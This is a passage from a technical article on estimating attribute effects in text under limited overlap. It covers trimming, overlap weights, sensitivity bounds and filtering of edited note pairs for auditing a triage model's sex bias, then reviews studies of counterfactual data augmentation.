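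The design produces overlap by creating both versions of every argument, and anyone can read the pairs to check them. Other raters scored the texts' humility, and the researchers dropped the 5.95% of edits that moved it in the wrong direction. The remaining edits can still change more than humility. In a published example, "Gun control needs to be passed immediately" became "gun control should be passed soon", which also makes the demand less urgent. Editors raised humility in some texts and lowered it in others, so the effects of some of their habits should cancel, for much the same reason as in double rewriting.

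Tierney and colleagues also used these results as a benchmark for other methods. They created confounding by selecting texts based on their respectfulness and adjusting the ratings, then tried to recover the known effect. Inverse-probability weighting based on simple word counts almost always came close to that effect. Gui and Veitch's method failed for every outcome. In all 100 simulated datasets, it gave at least one text a propensity score of 0 or 1, which made the estimate impossible to compute. Limiting the scores to between 0.1 and 0.9 gave estimates close to the unadjusted ones.

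Tierney and colleagues conclude that large representations can encode the attribute itself and so destroy overlap. Judging by their figures, this is probably only part of the explanation. In one dataset, between 15% and 33% of the scores from Gui and Veitch's method were outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the outcome, compared with 17% for word counts. The method therefore failed even for outcomes where its overlap was about as good as with word counts. Missing confounders would explain this better, and Tierney and colleagues also suspect that the representations missed them. Word counts also gave wrong estimates when the researchers used them to predict outcomes instead of to calculate weights.

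### When the outcome is a language model's output

These methods estimate how people respond to texts, but an auditor could also apply them to a triage model. The auditor would run the model on natural notes about men and women and adjust for the differences between the notes, without editing any of them. This avoids the unfamiliar texts and off-target changes that edits can introduce.

Some of the conditions are easier to meet with a language model than with human readers. Apart from random sampling, a model's output depends only on its input, so there are no differences between readers to account for. The auditor can also collect outputs for far more notes than people could rate, which should improve the outcome predictions. But a model may respond to small details anywhere in a note. Confounding could then be spread across the whole text, the situation in which selecting a few words made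 the estimate worse.

The condition that readers perceive the intended attribute may not hold when the reader is a language model. OLMo2 responded to African American Vernacular English but never identified the user as Black when asked. If the labels come from people or another classifier, the estimate describes the effect of the labeled attribute, whether or not the model recognizes it.

Access to the model doesn't supply the missing prediction either. Running it on a man's note gives the output for that note, but the output for a female version has to be estimated from women's notes or obtained by editing the man's note. The edited note may again fall outside the training distribution.

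The auditor can't answer that question by adjusting for the text. In the earlier example of a hundred vignettes, both versions of each vignette have the same complaint, so adjusting for it leaves the misleading average of 7.6 points unchanged. Natural notes would include no women with prostate trouble, so the auditor would have to drop the prostate cases or extrapolate from other complaints.

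## Keeping only supported comparisons: trimming, weighting and matching

When overlap is missing, statisticians usually drop the cases that have no counterpart, or give them less weight, and estimate the effect for the rest. The estimate is more reliable but describes a different set of cases.

A new invented archive shows how much the choice of method can matter. It holds 300 natural notes, and we assume we know how much the word "female" raises a triage model's urgency rating for each complaint.

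| Complaint | Notes | Propensity score (share of women) | Effect of "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 100 | 0.50 | 2 points |
| Gout | 100 | 0.20 | 5 points |
| Groin hernia | 100 | 0.05 | 11 points |

The average effect over all 300 notes is 6 points. A researcher who compares unedited notes has only five women's notes for estimating the hernia effect.

### The 0.1 to 0.9 rule

The best-known rule comes from Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*. It discards every case with an estimated propensity score below 0.1 or above 0.9. The estimand becomes

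τ_trim = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | 0.1 ≤ e(X) ≤ 0.9]

In the archive, this rule drops the hernia notes and leaves (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5 points.

The purpose of the rule is precision. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the variance of the best estimate from n cases is roughly

(σ² / n) × average of 1 / [e(X)(1 − e(X))]

where σ² is the variance of the outcome among similar cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 notes have a score of 0.5 and the other 100 have a score of 0.01. The average of the last term is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 101 = 13.7, so the variance is 0.0137σ². Without the 100 extreme notes it is 4σ² / 900 = 0.0044σ². Throwing away a tenth of the data reduces the variance by two-thirds.

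Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, an earlier version of the same work, derive the cutoff α that makes the variance as small as possible. When trimming helps, α solves

1 / [α(1 − α)] = 2 × E[ 1 / (e(X)(1 − e(X))) | α ≤ e(X) ≤ 1 − α ]

Trimming should stop when the most extreme cases still in the sample add twice as much variance as the average case. For many distributions of scores, keeping the cases with scores from 0.1 to 0.9 approximates this rule well.

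In a well-known dataset on a labor market program, the optimal trimming rule drops 2,363 of 2,675 people. Crump and colleagues calculate that this divides the variance by 160,000, because most of the comparison group was nothing like the participants. They recommend reporting the trimmed estimate alongside the imprecise one for the full sample, and they don't argue that the remaining 12% are of special interest. They choose the cutoff without looking at outcomes, so that nobody can pick a sample to get a preferred result.

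A fixed cutoff can also remove cases for a reason unrelated to the text. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016) point out in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* that scores move towards 0 or 1 whenever one group is much larger than the other. If women made up 5% of an archive and sex were unrelated to anything else in the notes, every score would be 0.05 and the cutoff would discard the whole archive.

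### Smoother weights

A hard cutoff turns small errors in the estimated score into decisions about who belongs in the study. A note with a score of 0.101 counts fully, while one with 0.099 doesn't count at all, and a slightly different sample might have reversed them. Yang and Ding (2017), in *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores*, replace the cutoff with a steep slope:

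weight = Φ_ε(e(X) − 0.1) × Φ_ε(0.9 − e(X))

Φ_ε is the cumulative normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. If ε is 0.001, notes with scores of 0.099, 0.100 and 0.101 get weights of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.84. The estimand is the average effect under these weights, and it approaches τ_trim as ε shrinks. In the archive, the estimand is still 3.5 points because no score is near a cutoff.

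This improves the confidence interval because researchers can use the bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis on resampled data, to include the uncertainty about which cases to keep. Yang and Ding recommend trying several small values of ε, since a larger one moves the estimand further from τ_trim and a smaller one increases the variance.

In their simulations, smoothing improved precision only slightly. With 500 cases and strongly separated groups, it reduced the variance from 0.0471 to 0.0445 in one setting. A wrong propensity model caused much larger errors. In another setting, where the model was wrong and the true effect was 5.96, the estimates averaged between 8.93 and 9.07 whether the cutoff was hard or smooth. With long texts, where the propensity model is a classifier that takes the whole note as input, the classifier's quality probably matters more than the shape of the cutoff.

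Overlap weights need no cutoff. Li and colleagues weight each case by its probability of belonging to the opposite group:

weight of a woman's note = 1 − e(X)

weight of a man's note = e(X)

A woman's note with a score of 0.01 would count as 100 notes under inverse-probability weighting, but here its weight is 0.99. No weight can exceed 1. The estimand is the average effect in what they call the overlap population:

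τ_overlap = E[ e(X)(1 − e(X)) × (Y(1) − Y(0)) ] / E[ e(X)(1 − e(X)) ]

For the archive this gives

(0.25 × 2 + 0.16 × 5 + 0.0475 × 11) / (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.0475) ≈ 4.0

Crump and colleagues had already shown that, when the variance of outcomes is constant, this weighting gives the most precise estimate of any weighted average effect. They regarded the population it describes as a statistical convenience. Li and colleagues think it is often the population of interest, because it consists mainly of the kinds of patients who receive each treatment in substantial numbers under current practice. This argument applies only loosely to a patient's sex, which nobody assigns as a treatment. In an audit, the overlap population consists mainly of notes that would leave a reader unsure whether the patient is a man or a woman.

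If the propensity scores come from a logistic regression, overlap weights also give the two groups exactly the same average for every feature in that regression. With text, one could balance hundreds of features this way, but Li and colleagues warn that a richer model shrinks many of the weights towards zero and makes the estimate less precise. This is another form of the fidelity-overlap trade-off.

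### Dropping extreme contributions

Chaudhuri and Hill (2024), in *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects*, trim for a different purpose. They want to keep the original estimand, the average effect over everyone. In inverse-probability weighting, each case contributes

Zᵢ = Yᵢ / e(Xᵢ) for a woman's note

Zᵢ = −Yᵢ / (1 − e(Xᵢ)) for a man's note

and the average of Z estimates the effect. Suppose that Y is again 1 for an urgent case and 0 otherwise. A woman's note with a score of 0.01 then contributes 100 if the case is urgent and nothing if it isn't. Trimming by score would remove the note either way, although only the urgent one makes the estimate unstable.

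Their method removes a few of the largest contributions, with the share removed shrinking as the sample grows, and then estimates and corrects the resulting bias. In their simulations, it had low bias after removing very few cases, while trimming by score had to remove a substantial part of the sample to do as well. For the archive, the estimand stays at 6 points. The method requires every score to be strictly between 0 and 1, so it can't recover an effect for a combination that never occurs.

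A cruder version, in which auditors of edited text discard the pairs with the largest changes in output, can remove real effects. In the earlier example of 100 vignettes, dropping the 20 largest changes would leave exactly the right answer of 2 points. But if ten of the sound vignettes had real effects of 40 points, auditors would drop those first and mistake their most important finding for noise.

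### How much could the dropped cases matter?

Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, ask how wrong a trimmed estimate could be as an estimate for everyone. They split the full average into two contributions:

τ = τ₊ + τ₋

τ₊ is the share of cases with enough overlap multiplied by their average effect, and τ₋ is the same product for the other cases. In the archive, τ₊ is ⅔ × 3.5 ≈ 2.33 and τ₋ is ⅓ × 11 ≈ 3.67. They estimate τ₊ in the usual way and put worst-case limits on τ₋.

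Any such limits need an assumption about cases that nobody has observed. Theirs is that similar cases have similar outcomes. If f(x, z) is the expected outcome for a case with features x and attribute value z, then for any two cases

|f(x, z) − f(x̃, z)| ≤ L × distance between x and x̃

King and Zeng used the same kind of limit on slopes in their proof about extreme counterfactuals. If the woman's note nearest to a dropped man's note is at distance d and has an expected rating of y, the missing rating must be between y − Ld and y + Ld. If this restricts the hernia effect to between 1 and 14 points, the average over the whole archive is between (2 + 5 + 1) / 3 ≈ 2.7 and (2 + 5 + 14) / 3 = 7.

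Nobody knows L, so Ma and colleagues raise it step by step to find the value at which the conclusion would change. They judge which values are realistic by how steeply the fitted outcome changes among cases with good overlap.

They first tested this on simulated data with one feature and extreme propensity scores at both ends of its range. They chose the trimming cutoff that gave the shortest confidence interval, as a researcher might. As the region with poor overlap widened, the share of trimmed intervals that contained the full average effect fell sharply. Their interval for τ₋ was reliable when they set L at the 95th percentile of the slopes in the overlap region, but could be too narrow at the 80th percentile.

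The second test used an experiment from Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Because the bonuses were randomized, the researchers knew the effect in their subsample of 539 people. They then simulated observational datasets in which overlap was worst among the people with the most extreme estimated effects. The trimmed intervals again missed the full effect more and more often, while the interval for τ₋ contained the true value in every run. The simulation was designed to be difficult for trimming, but an audit can easily resemble it, since the most unusual texts may also produce the largest effects.

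The smoothness assumption is the weak point for language models. Adding "no" before "chest pain" barely changes the distance between notes by most measures, but it should greatly change the urgency. The *Double Perturbation* study showed that swapping "film" for "movie" can flip a sentiment label. Slopes measured on ordinary notes may also be a poor guide to how a model responds to strange ones.

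The same framework can help decide which new data to collect. In another simulation by Ma and colleagues, overlap was poor both in the middle of the feature's range and at its ends, and propensity scores were almost equally extreme in both places. Collecting more data in the middle, where outcomes could already be inferred from both sides, left the coverage of the trimmed interval at 5%, but collecting it at the ends raised coverage to 90%. An auditor who can afford to commission a few natural notes should likewise start with the patients least like any in the archive, and the propensity score alone won't identify them.

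### Extrapolating back to the full average

Orihara, Komukai and Li (2026), in *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation*, use a series of stable estimates to work back to the unstable one. They weight the population by

[e(X)(1 − e(X))]^β

Setting β to 1 gives the overlap population, and setting it to 0 weights every case equally. They estimate the effect at 50 values of β, none close to 0, then fit a polynomial curve to the estimates and extend it to β = 0.

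In the archive, the average effect is about 4.0 when β is 1 and about 4.8 when β is 0.5. A straight line through these two points reaches 5.7 at β = 0, close to the true average of 6.

In their main simulation, the true effect was 0.75, about a fifth of the cases received the treatment, and overlap was poor. The table shows results for samples of 2,000. Typical error is the root mean squared error, and coverage refers to the full average effect.

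| Method | Bias | Typical error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.190 | 0.812 | 65.3% |
| Hard trimming, optimal cutoff | 0.416 | 0.437 | 12.8% |
| Smooth trimming | 0.407 | 0.433 | 24.7% |
| Overlap weights | 0.367 | 0.384 | 10.5% |
| Extrapolation | 0.088 | 0.436 | 92.2% |

Trimming and overlap weights don't aim to estimate the full average. Their low coverage comes from reading their estimates as if they described everyone, not from a failure to estimate their own targets. Extrapolation was much less biased but more variable, and its typical error was slightly larger than that of overlap weights. Adding a correct outcome model reduced typical error considerably, to 0.303 for inverse-probability weighting and 0.237 for extrapolation.

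The main assumption is that a low-degree polynomial describes how the effect changes with β, including near zero, where the researcher has no estimates. The choice of degree can change the estimate substantially. In a study of smoking and lung function in young people, Orihara and colleagues estimated that smoking reduced the volume of air they could forcibly exhale by 0.080 liters using a straight line and 0.198 liters using a fourth-degree curve. Both confidence intervals included zero.

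Before this analysis, they excluded all children under nine because none of them smoked. Extrapolation couldn't have helped with that group, because a case with a propensity score of exactly 0 has a weight of 0 for every β above 0 and so never influences the curve. Prostate records about women would drop out of the calculation for the same reason.

### Filtering edited pairs

An auditor with edited pairs can trim by dropping those in which either version is incoherent or very unlikely. A clinician or a language model can look for contradictions, or the auditor can set a limit on how much the log-likelihoods of the two versions may differ. The estimand is then

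τ_kept = average of [f(x′) − f(x)] over the pairs that pass

and the claim covers only those texts. Because the auditor has both outputs for every pair, no weights are needed.

This also removes the main argument for a cutoff of 0.1. Crump and colleagues chose it to avoid noisy estimates from small groups, whereas an audit filter is supposed to identify texts that people would plausibly write. About 1% of breast cancers occur in men. If an ordinary breast cancer note is 99 times as likely to be about a woman as about a man, the log-likelihoods of its two versions differ by about 4.6 nats. The 0.1 cutoff allows a difference of only 2.2 nats, so it would drop the pair, even though oncologists do write notes about men with breast cancer. A cutoff of 0.001 allows 6.9 nats, so it would keep the pair and still drop the earlier prostate record, whose versions differed by 8.5.

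Now suppose that a filter screens the 100 vignettes from the earlier example. It removes 18 of the 20 contradictory pairs and, by mistake, 10 of the 80 sound ones. That leaves

(70 × 2 + 2 × 30) / 72 = 200 / 72 ≈ 2.8

The unfiltered average was 7.6 points and the correct value for sound vignettes is 2 points, so the filter removes most of the error. The two contradictory pairs it left in make up under 3% of the remaining sample but account for 30% of the total change.

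Wrongly dropping ten sound pairs did no harm here because every sound pair had the same effect. Suppose those ten had effects of 9 points and the other seventy had effects of 1. The average over all 80 is still 2, and the filtered estimate is (70 × 1 + 2 × 30) / 72 ≈ 1.8. The estimate is close to 2 only because wrongly keeping two unsound pairs raises it almost as much as dropping the ten sound pairs lowers it.

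None of the language-model studies discussed so far has shown that the average effect among pairs kept by a likelihood or coherence filter recovers a known effect. The simulations of trimming used numerical features, and their results may not carry over to edited prose. A direct test would start with vignettes for which clinicians have written natural male and female versions. The researcher would automatically edit the male versions into female ones, filter the resulting pairs, and compare their average effect with the average from the clinicians' versions of the same vignettes. Repeating the test with several filter cutoffs would show how much the estimate depends on the cutoff.

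Likelihood filters tend to favor polished rewrites over hurried notes, so the original note and its rewrite both have to pass the same test. A fluent rewrite that makes the patient sound anxious will still pass.

### Bounds for the dropped pairs

If the auditor wants to make a claim about all 100 vignettes, the simplest approach is to assume nothing about the 28 dropped ones except the limits of the scale. Ratings run from 0 to 100, so natural versions of these texts could shift by anything from −100 to +100 points. The average over all 100 is then between

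(200 − 2,800) / 100 = −26 and (200 + 2,800) / 100 = 30

These limits use the ratings from all 72 remaining pairs without correction, including the two contradictory pairs. They are also wider than necessary, because the auditor knows each original's rating, and a vignette rated 50 can't rise or fall by more than 50 points. If the 28 originals have an average rating of 50, the range narrows to between −12 and 16. Li and colleagues credit Charles Manski with showing in 1990 that a bounded outcome gives limits of this kind on an average treatment effect.

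For most of the dropped vignettes, however, neither range is meaningful, because bounds describe an unknown quantity and the effect is undefined for a prostate record with no natural female version. Including such records makes an undefined effect look like uncertainty about the model.

The filter was wrong to drop the ten sound vignettes, whose female versions read naturally. The auditor already has those versions, and anyone could restore them by reading just the 28 dropped pairs. That would improve the estimate more than calculating any bounds.

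### Pairs drawn from real data

Another way to avoid implausible edits is to pair texts that already exist, as Mayne and colleagues did in their study of models' explanations. They tested 18 models on 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. With the explanations, observers made 11% to 37% fewer errors in predicting a model's next answer.

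The pairs can differ in two features because an explanation should also cover combinations of features. An audit for sex bias would have to keep only the pairs that differ in sex alone.

With templated records, such pairs have no leftover confounding. The two real patients may differ in many ways, but the model receives only their descriptions, which differ only in the patient's sex. A clean edit of one description would produce the same text as the other, but matching also ensures that both descriptions occur in the data.

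Exact matches quickly become scarce as the number of features grows. Suppose 1,000 records, half about women and half about men, have ten other yes-or-no features that are independent and evenly split. About 39% of the records will match at least one record of the opposite sex on all ten features. With twenty such features, only about 1 in 2,000 will have an exact match.

Free text makes exact matching impossible, so the researcher must match on a few features and accept differences in the rest. Suppose an auditor pairs men's and women's notes that have the same complaint and ages within five years of each other. If the women in these pairs are two years older on average and the model adds half a point of urgency per year of age, matching leaves a bias of 1 point, and a true sex effect of 2 points would appear as 3. The auditor can measure the age gap and adjust for it, but the notes may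 also differ in unrecorded ways, such as tone, length or the order of the findings. When Mayne and colleagues extended their method to a dataset of written questions, they went back to using a language model to generate the counterfactuals.

Matching also changes the estimand. If we pair each woman's note in the archive with a different man's note about the same complaint, we get 50 chest-pain pairs, 20 gout pairs and 5 hernia pairs. The average effect is

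(50 × 2 + 20 × 5 + 5 × 11) / 75 = 3.4

Weighting each note's effect by the smaller of e(X) and 1 − e(X) gives the same figure. Li and colleagues list these weights as the counterpart of pair matching. The hernia notes make up a third of the archive but only a fifteenth of the pairs.

### Rare patients

Leaving out unusual cases is sometimes right. Yang and Ding give the example of a chemotherapy that patients with stage I breast cancer have never received. Clinicians redefine the study to cover only stages II to IV, which doesn't exclude anything people need to know.

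Some unusual edits describe patients whom hospitals do see, such as men with breast cancer. Suppose that two of 100 vignettes describe breast cancer, and that changing the patient from a woman to a man lowers the model's urgency score by 40 points in those two and has no effect in the other 98. The average effect is −0.8 points, which already hides a serious problem. If a filter drops the two unusual pairs, the average becomes zero, and the auditors would conclude that the model treats men and women alike.

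Likelihood filters carry another risk because the reference model has its own stereotypes. If it associates surgeons with men, it will assign a lower probability to the female version of a note about a surgeon. The filter is then more likely to remove patients who don't fit the stereotype, and these may be the patients a biased triage model treats worst. A filter based on the audited model's own probabilities could hide that model's bias in the same way.

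An auditor can limit this danger by publishing the dropped pairs and the reason for dropping each one. A contradictory prostate record can stay out, but a vignette with stray pronouns needs a better edit. For a man with breast cancer, the auditor can look for a real note or ask a clinician to write one, then report the result separately so that an average over a hundred ordinary patients doesn't hide it.

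## What training on edited texts shows

A developer can train a model on unfamiliar edits instead of dropping them. Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of examples to the training data so that the model learns which features matter. After a model has trained on thousands of edited texts, similar edits fall within its training distribution. Comparing it with a model trained without them might show how much unfamiliarity distorts the response to an edit.

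Each edited copy needs a label. The copy gets the opposite label if the edited feature should affect the label, as the opinion in a film review should. It keeps the original label if the feature shouldn't affect it, as a patient's sex shouldn't for most complaints.

Retrained copies of a model can respond differently to an edit when the training data lacks support for it, so training on edits should make their responses more alike. Training on texts with deleted words similarly made BERT's results more consistent. Accuracy on new, unedited texts may not rise, because the model may already handle them well. Most augmentation studies measure this accuracy, so they provide limited evidence about support.

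### Human edits of reviews and sentence pairs

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the opinion in 2,440 film reviews while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Other workers edited sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset whose three labels describe how a hypothesis relates to a premise. They changed one sentence in each pair to make a new version for each of the other two labels.

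The table compares classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with classifiers trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revised versions.

| Training data | Linear classifier, original reviews | Linear classifier, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| Originals and revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

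The linear classifier did little better than guessing on revised reviews when its training data included none. It had learned to treat words like "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive. Workers left those words in place when they reversed a review's sentiment, so in the combined data each word appears under both labels and no longer helps predict the label. BERT lost much less accuracy, perhaps because its pretraining included text in which such associations don't hold.

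Augmentation also usually improved accuracy on natural text from other sources. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of classifier, the version trained with augmentation was more accurate in 14 of 15 comparisons.

Part of the gain on revised reviews may come from learning how the workers edit. They often used the same devices, such as adding "supposed to be" before a compliment or putting scare quotes around it. A BERT classifier trained to tell revised reviews from originals was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sentence pairs showed little or no sign of such habits, since the best classifier was only 3 points more accurate than always giving the most common answer.

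There is also more than one way to turn a review into its opposite. When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed had an average similarity of only 25.5%, and the figure was lower for longer reviews. If a model is trained on one worker's revisions, another worker's may still fall outside its training distribution.

### The same number of ordinary examples

An augmented dataset is larger than the original, and more data usually helps. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) therefore compares RoBERTa models trained on three sets of sentence pairs: 1,700 originals, those originals plus their edits (8,300 in total), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. It tests the models on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with text from ten other sources.

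Training on the augmented set worked better than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the 8,300 ordinary pairs. Minimal edits leave most of the words unchanged, so they add little variety. The originals contained about 21,500 different four-word sequences, the augmented set 42,500 and the ordinary pairs 60,200.

Training on the edits hurt performance on one test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis without changing the correct label. The augmented models did worse on this test than either of the other groups, including the models trained on only the 1,700 originals.

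In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found instead that augmented data generally worked better than the same amount of ordinary data, even on sentence pairs, except with an older type of network. They also kept the version of each model that did best on the training set, while Huang and colleagues used a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. Any general advantage of augmentation seems too small to appear reliably when such training choices vary.

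### Useful features that nobody edits

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how training on edited texts can make a model worse. For example, a premise might describe a lady whose two children are eating pizza. The hypothesis that the two children are eating something follows from it, and changing "eating" to "drinking" produces a contradiction. A model trained on many such pairs can predict every label correctly from the verb alone. It will then miss the contradiction when "two" is changed to "three".

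They make the argument exact with a linear model, and a version with three features is enough to follow it. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and

x₁ = a₁y + noise

x₂ = a₂y + noise

s = y + noise

The noise terms are independent with variance 1, and a₁² + a₂² = 1. The features x₁ and x₂ predict the label in both the training data and later data. The feature s predicts it only in the training data and is pure noise later, like the word "horror" in a collection where horror films happen to get bad reviews.

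Least squares on the original data gives the weights

a₁/3 for x₁, a₂/3 for x₂, 1/3 for s

so the model relies on s. Now add a copy of every example in which an editor has reversed both useful features and the label but left s alone. Every value of s then occurs equally often with both labels, and the weights become

a₁/2, a₂/2, 0

This is the best linear rule for data in which s is noise. But if the editor reverses only x₁, then x₂ also occurs equally often with both labels, and the weights are

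a₁/(1 + a₁²), 0, 0

The model has no way to tell a useful feature that nobody edited from a misleading one, so it drops both.

To compare the two flawed models, take the average squared gap between each one's predictions and those of the best rule, on data in which s is noise:

without augmentation: 1/6

with edits to x₁ only: 1/2 − a₁²/(1 + a₁²)

If x₁ carries a quarter of the useful signal (a₁² = 0.25), the second error is 0.30, nearly twice the first. If it carries four-fifths, the second error is 0.06, about a third of the first. Under these formulas, the two errors are equal when a₁² = 0.5. Joshi and He state a higher threshold, about 0.767, below which partial edits do harm.

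They sorted the SNLI revisions by type to look for the same pattern in real edits. They trained each model on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, and the baseline on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on three types of edited pair.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
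| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Each augmented model did better than the baseline on the type of edit it was trained on and worse on the others. Including more types of edit in a training set of the same size raised accuracy on MNLI, which also suggests that a narrow range of edits is part of the problem.

The results also allow a rough check of whether familiar edits make copies of a model more alike. Joshi and He trained every model with five random seeds, and repeated the experiment on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions about passages. That gives six cases in which a model's test edits were of the type it had trained on. Compared with the baseline, the spread in accuracy across seeds fell in three cases and rose in three. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because five seeds give a crude estimate of the spread. Two copies can also have the same accuracy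 while disagreeing about many individual texts, and that disagreement is what matters for an effect estimate.

Fan and colleagues call the neglect of unedited features "myopia". They noticed that models trained on edited reviews misclassify sentences whose structure carries the meaning, such as one that calls a film predictable and then praises its style and depth. Minimal edits mostly change words and rarely change structure. To address this, Fan and colleagues add two penalties during training. One favors features that predict the label in both the original and the edited data, and the other keeps the model's representations of an original text and its edited version similar in the parts that don't affect the label.

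The remedy raised average accuracy on outside data by 1.0 to 5.9 points. RoBERTa trained on the original reviews alone averaged 90.3%. Adding one set of automatic edits lowered this to 81.6%, and adding another lowered it to 83.8%. The remedy raised these averages to 87.5%, the largest gain, and 88.8%, but both were still below the average without edits. With human edits, the remedy raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%.

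### Biases that edits strengthen

Workers who need to write a contradiction quickly often add "not". In SNLI, hypotheses with a negation word already tend to be contradictions, and Joshi and He found that the edited pairs strengthened this tendency. On the test that adds "and false is not true", accuracy fell from 57.5% with ordinary training pairs to 49.6% with edited ones. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, it fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

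The edited data also strengthened a pattern in ordinary SNLI, where a hypothesis that reuses nearly all the words of its premise tends to be labeled "follows from the premise." It is unclear whether this changed the models' behavior, because both kinds of model scored below 10% on the test for it.

Suppose a researcher measures the effect of adding a "not" to a hypothesis without changing the correct label. The augmented model has trained on more negated hypotheses than the original model, but the negation result suggests that its measured effect may be further from the correct one. The added support lets the training data determine the model's response, even when those data are wrong.

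### Guessed contexts and wrong labels

An editor often has to guess the circumstances that produced a text. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) describes a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. Helpfulness depends on what the review tells buyers about the product, and the classifier should ignore whether the reviewer liked it. To train the classifier to do this, an editor reverses the opinion in the review and keeps the helpfulness label.

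Suppose that 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic, and that half of each group like the product. Straightforward reviewers write positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. Sarcastic reviewers write positively about products they dislike and in a neutral tone about products they like. A positive review then has two possible sources:

| Source of the positive review | Probability | Version with the opposite opinion |
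|---|---|---|
| Straightforward reviewer who likes the product | 90% | Negative |
| Sarcastic reviewer who dislikes it | 10% | Neutral |

An editor who always assumes the most likely source writes only the negative version, so the classifier doesn't learn from that pair to treat the neutral version the same way. Mouli and colleagues prove that this kind of guessing never imposes more invariance than intended, and in general imposes less. They recommend sampling the possible contexts according to their probability, or showing annotators all the likely ones.

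The theorem doesn't quantify how much the missing versions matter in practice. In this example, neutral originals could fill the gap, because only a sarcastic reviewer who likes the product writes a neutral review. Reversing that reviewer's opinion produces a positive-sounding review, and the pair links the two tones. The problem is worse when the less likely context is also missing from the original data, as notes about pregnant transgender men often are.

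Edited texts can also have the wrong labels, because many automatic methods assume that a small edit leaves the label unchanged. Changing "This movie is great" to "This movie is supposed to be great" reverses it. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) train a second classifier that takes the original text, its label and the edited text, and predicts whether the label has changed. The method also looks for edits the classifier is uncertain about. With human labels for only 10% of the edited data, it reduced errors on outside datasets by 14% to 21%, about as much as a fully human-labeled dataset did.

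Even human-labeled examples may not make sense. The samples from the film-review task include "A dog is embraced by the dog", labeled positive, and its negation, labeled negative. A model can learn from these that "not" makes a review negative, but it will learn little about how people criticize films.

### Edits written by language models

Language models have made edited texts easy to produce. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a GPT model to edit reviews and sentence pairs so that their labels were reversed, then trained RoBERTa on the results. The full method also makes a copy of each text with some unimportant words hidden. It then uses contrastive learning, which trains the model to represent the original more like this copy and less like the reversed version.

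The table shows average accuracy on data from outside the training source. "Random changes" means randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing words while keeping the label.

| Training data or method | Sentiment | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85.6% | 73.6% |
| With random changes | 90.4% | 71.0% |
| With human edits | 88.9% | 71.6% |
| With GPT edits | 89.6% | 68.8% |
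| GPT edits and contrastive learning | 92.2% | 74.5% |

For sentiment, random changes helped more than careful human edits did, so much of the benefit of augmentation may come from training on more varied text, whether or not the edits isolate the feature that matters. For sentence pairs, every kind of extra data lowered accuracy unless the training also used the contrastive method. GPT edits alone lowered accuracy by almost 5 points, but the best result in the table used them together with the contrastive method.

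In one published example of these edits, the original review begins "Long, boring, blasphemous" and ends "Never have I been so glad to see ending credits roll." The human editor kept "Long" and made the viewer sad to see the credits. GPT changed "Long" to "Short" and wrote "Always have I been so happy to see the beginning credits roll." GPT's version is positive, but it changes the film's length and includes a sentence that hardly any viewer would write.

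Some newer methods control the edits more tightly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) prompts the model to edit only the premise. The same hypothesis then appears with different labels, so a classifier can't predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Human edits had a similar benefit in the 2019 study. A classifier given only hypotheses was right 69% of the time after training on all of SNLI, but 44% after training on the originals and their edits.

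*CoffeQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) uses edits to train a small model to imitate a larger one at answering questions about a passage. GPT-4o-mini picks a different answer of the same kind, such as another date, and rewrites the passage to support it. An edit is used for training only if the larger model gives the new answer and that answer is more predictable when the model can read the edited passage. The smaller T5 models trained on 32 pairs of original and edited passages scored 8.77 points higher in exact-match accuracy on a trivia dataset than those trained on originals alone with the same budget.

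This check resembles the filters for edited pairs in an audit. It removes edits that don't work and edits whose answer the larger model could have guessed without the passage. The gain therefore comes from training on edits that the larger model already handles, and we can't infer from it how training on the rejected edits would have turned out.

### Matched demographic prompts

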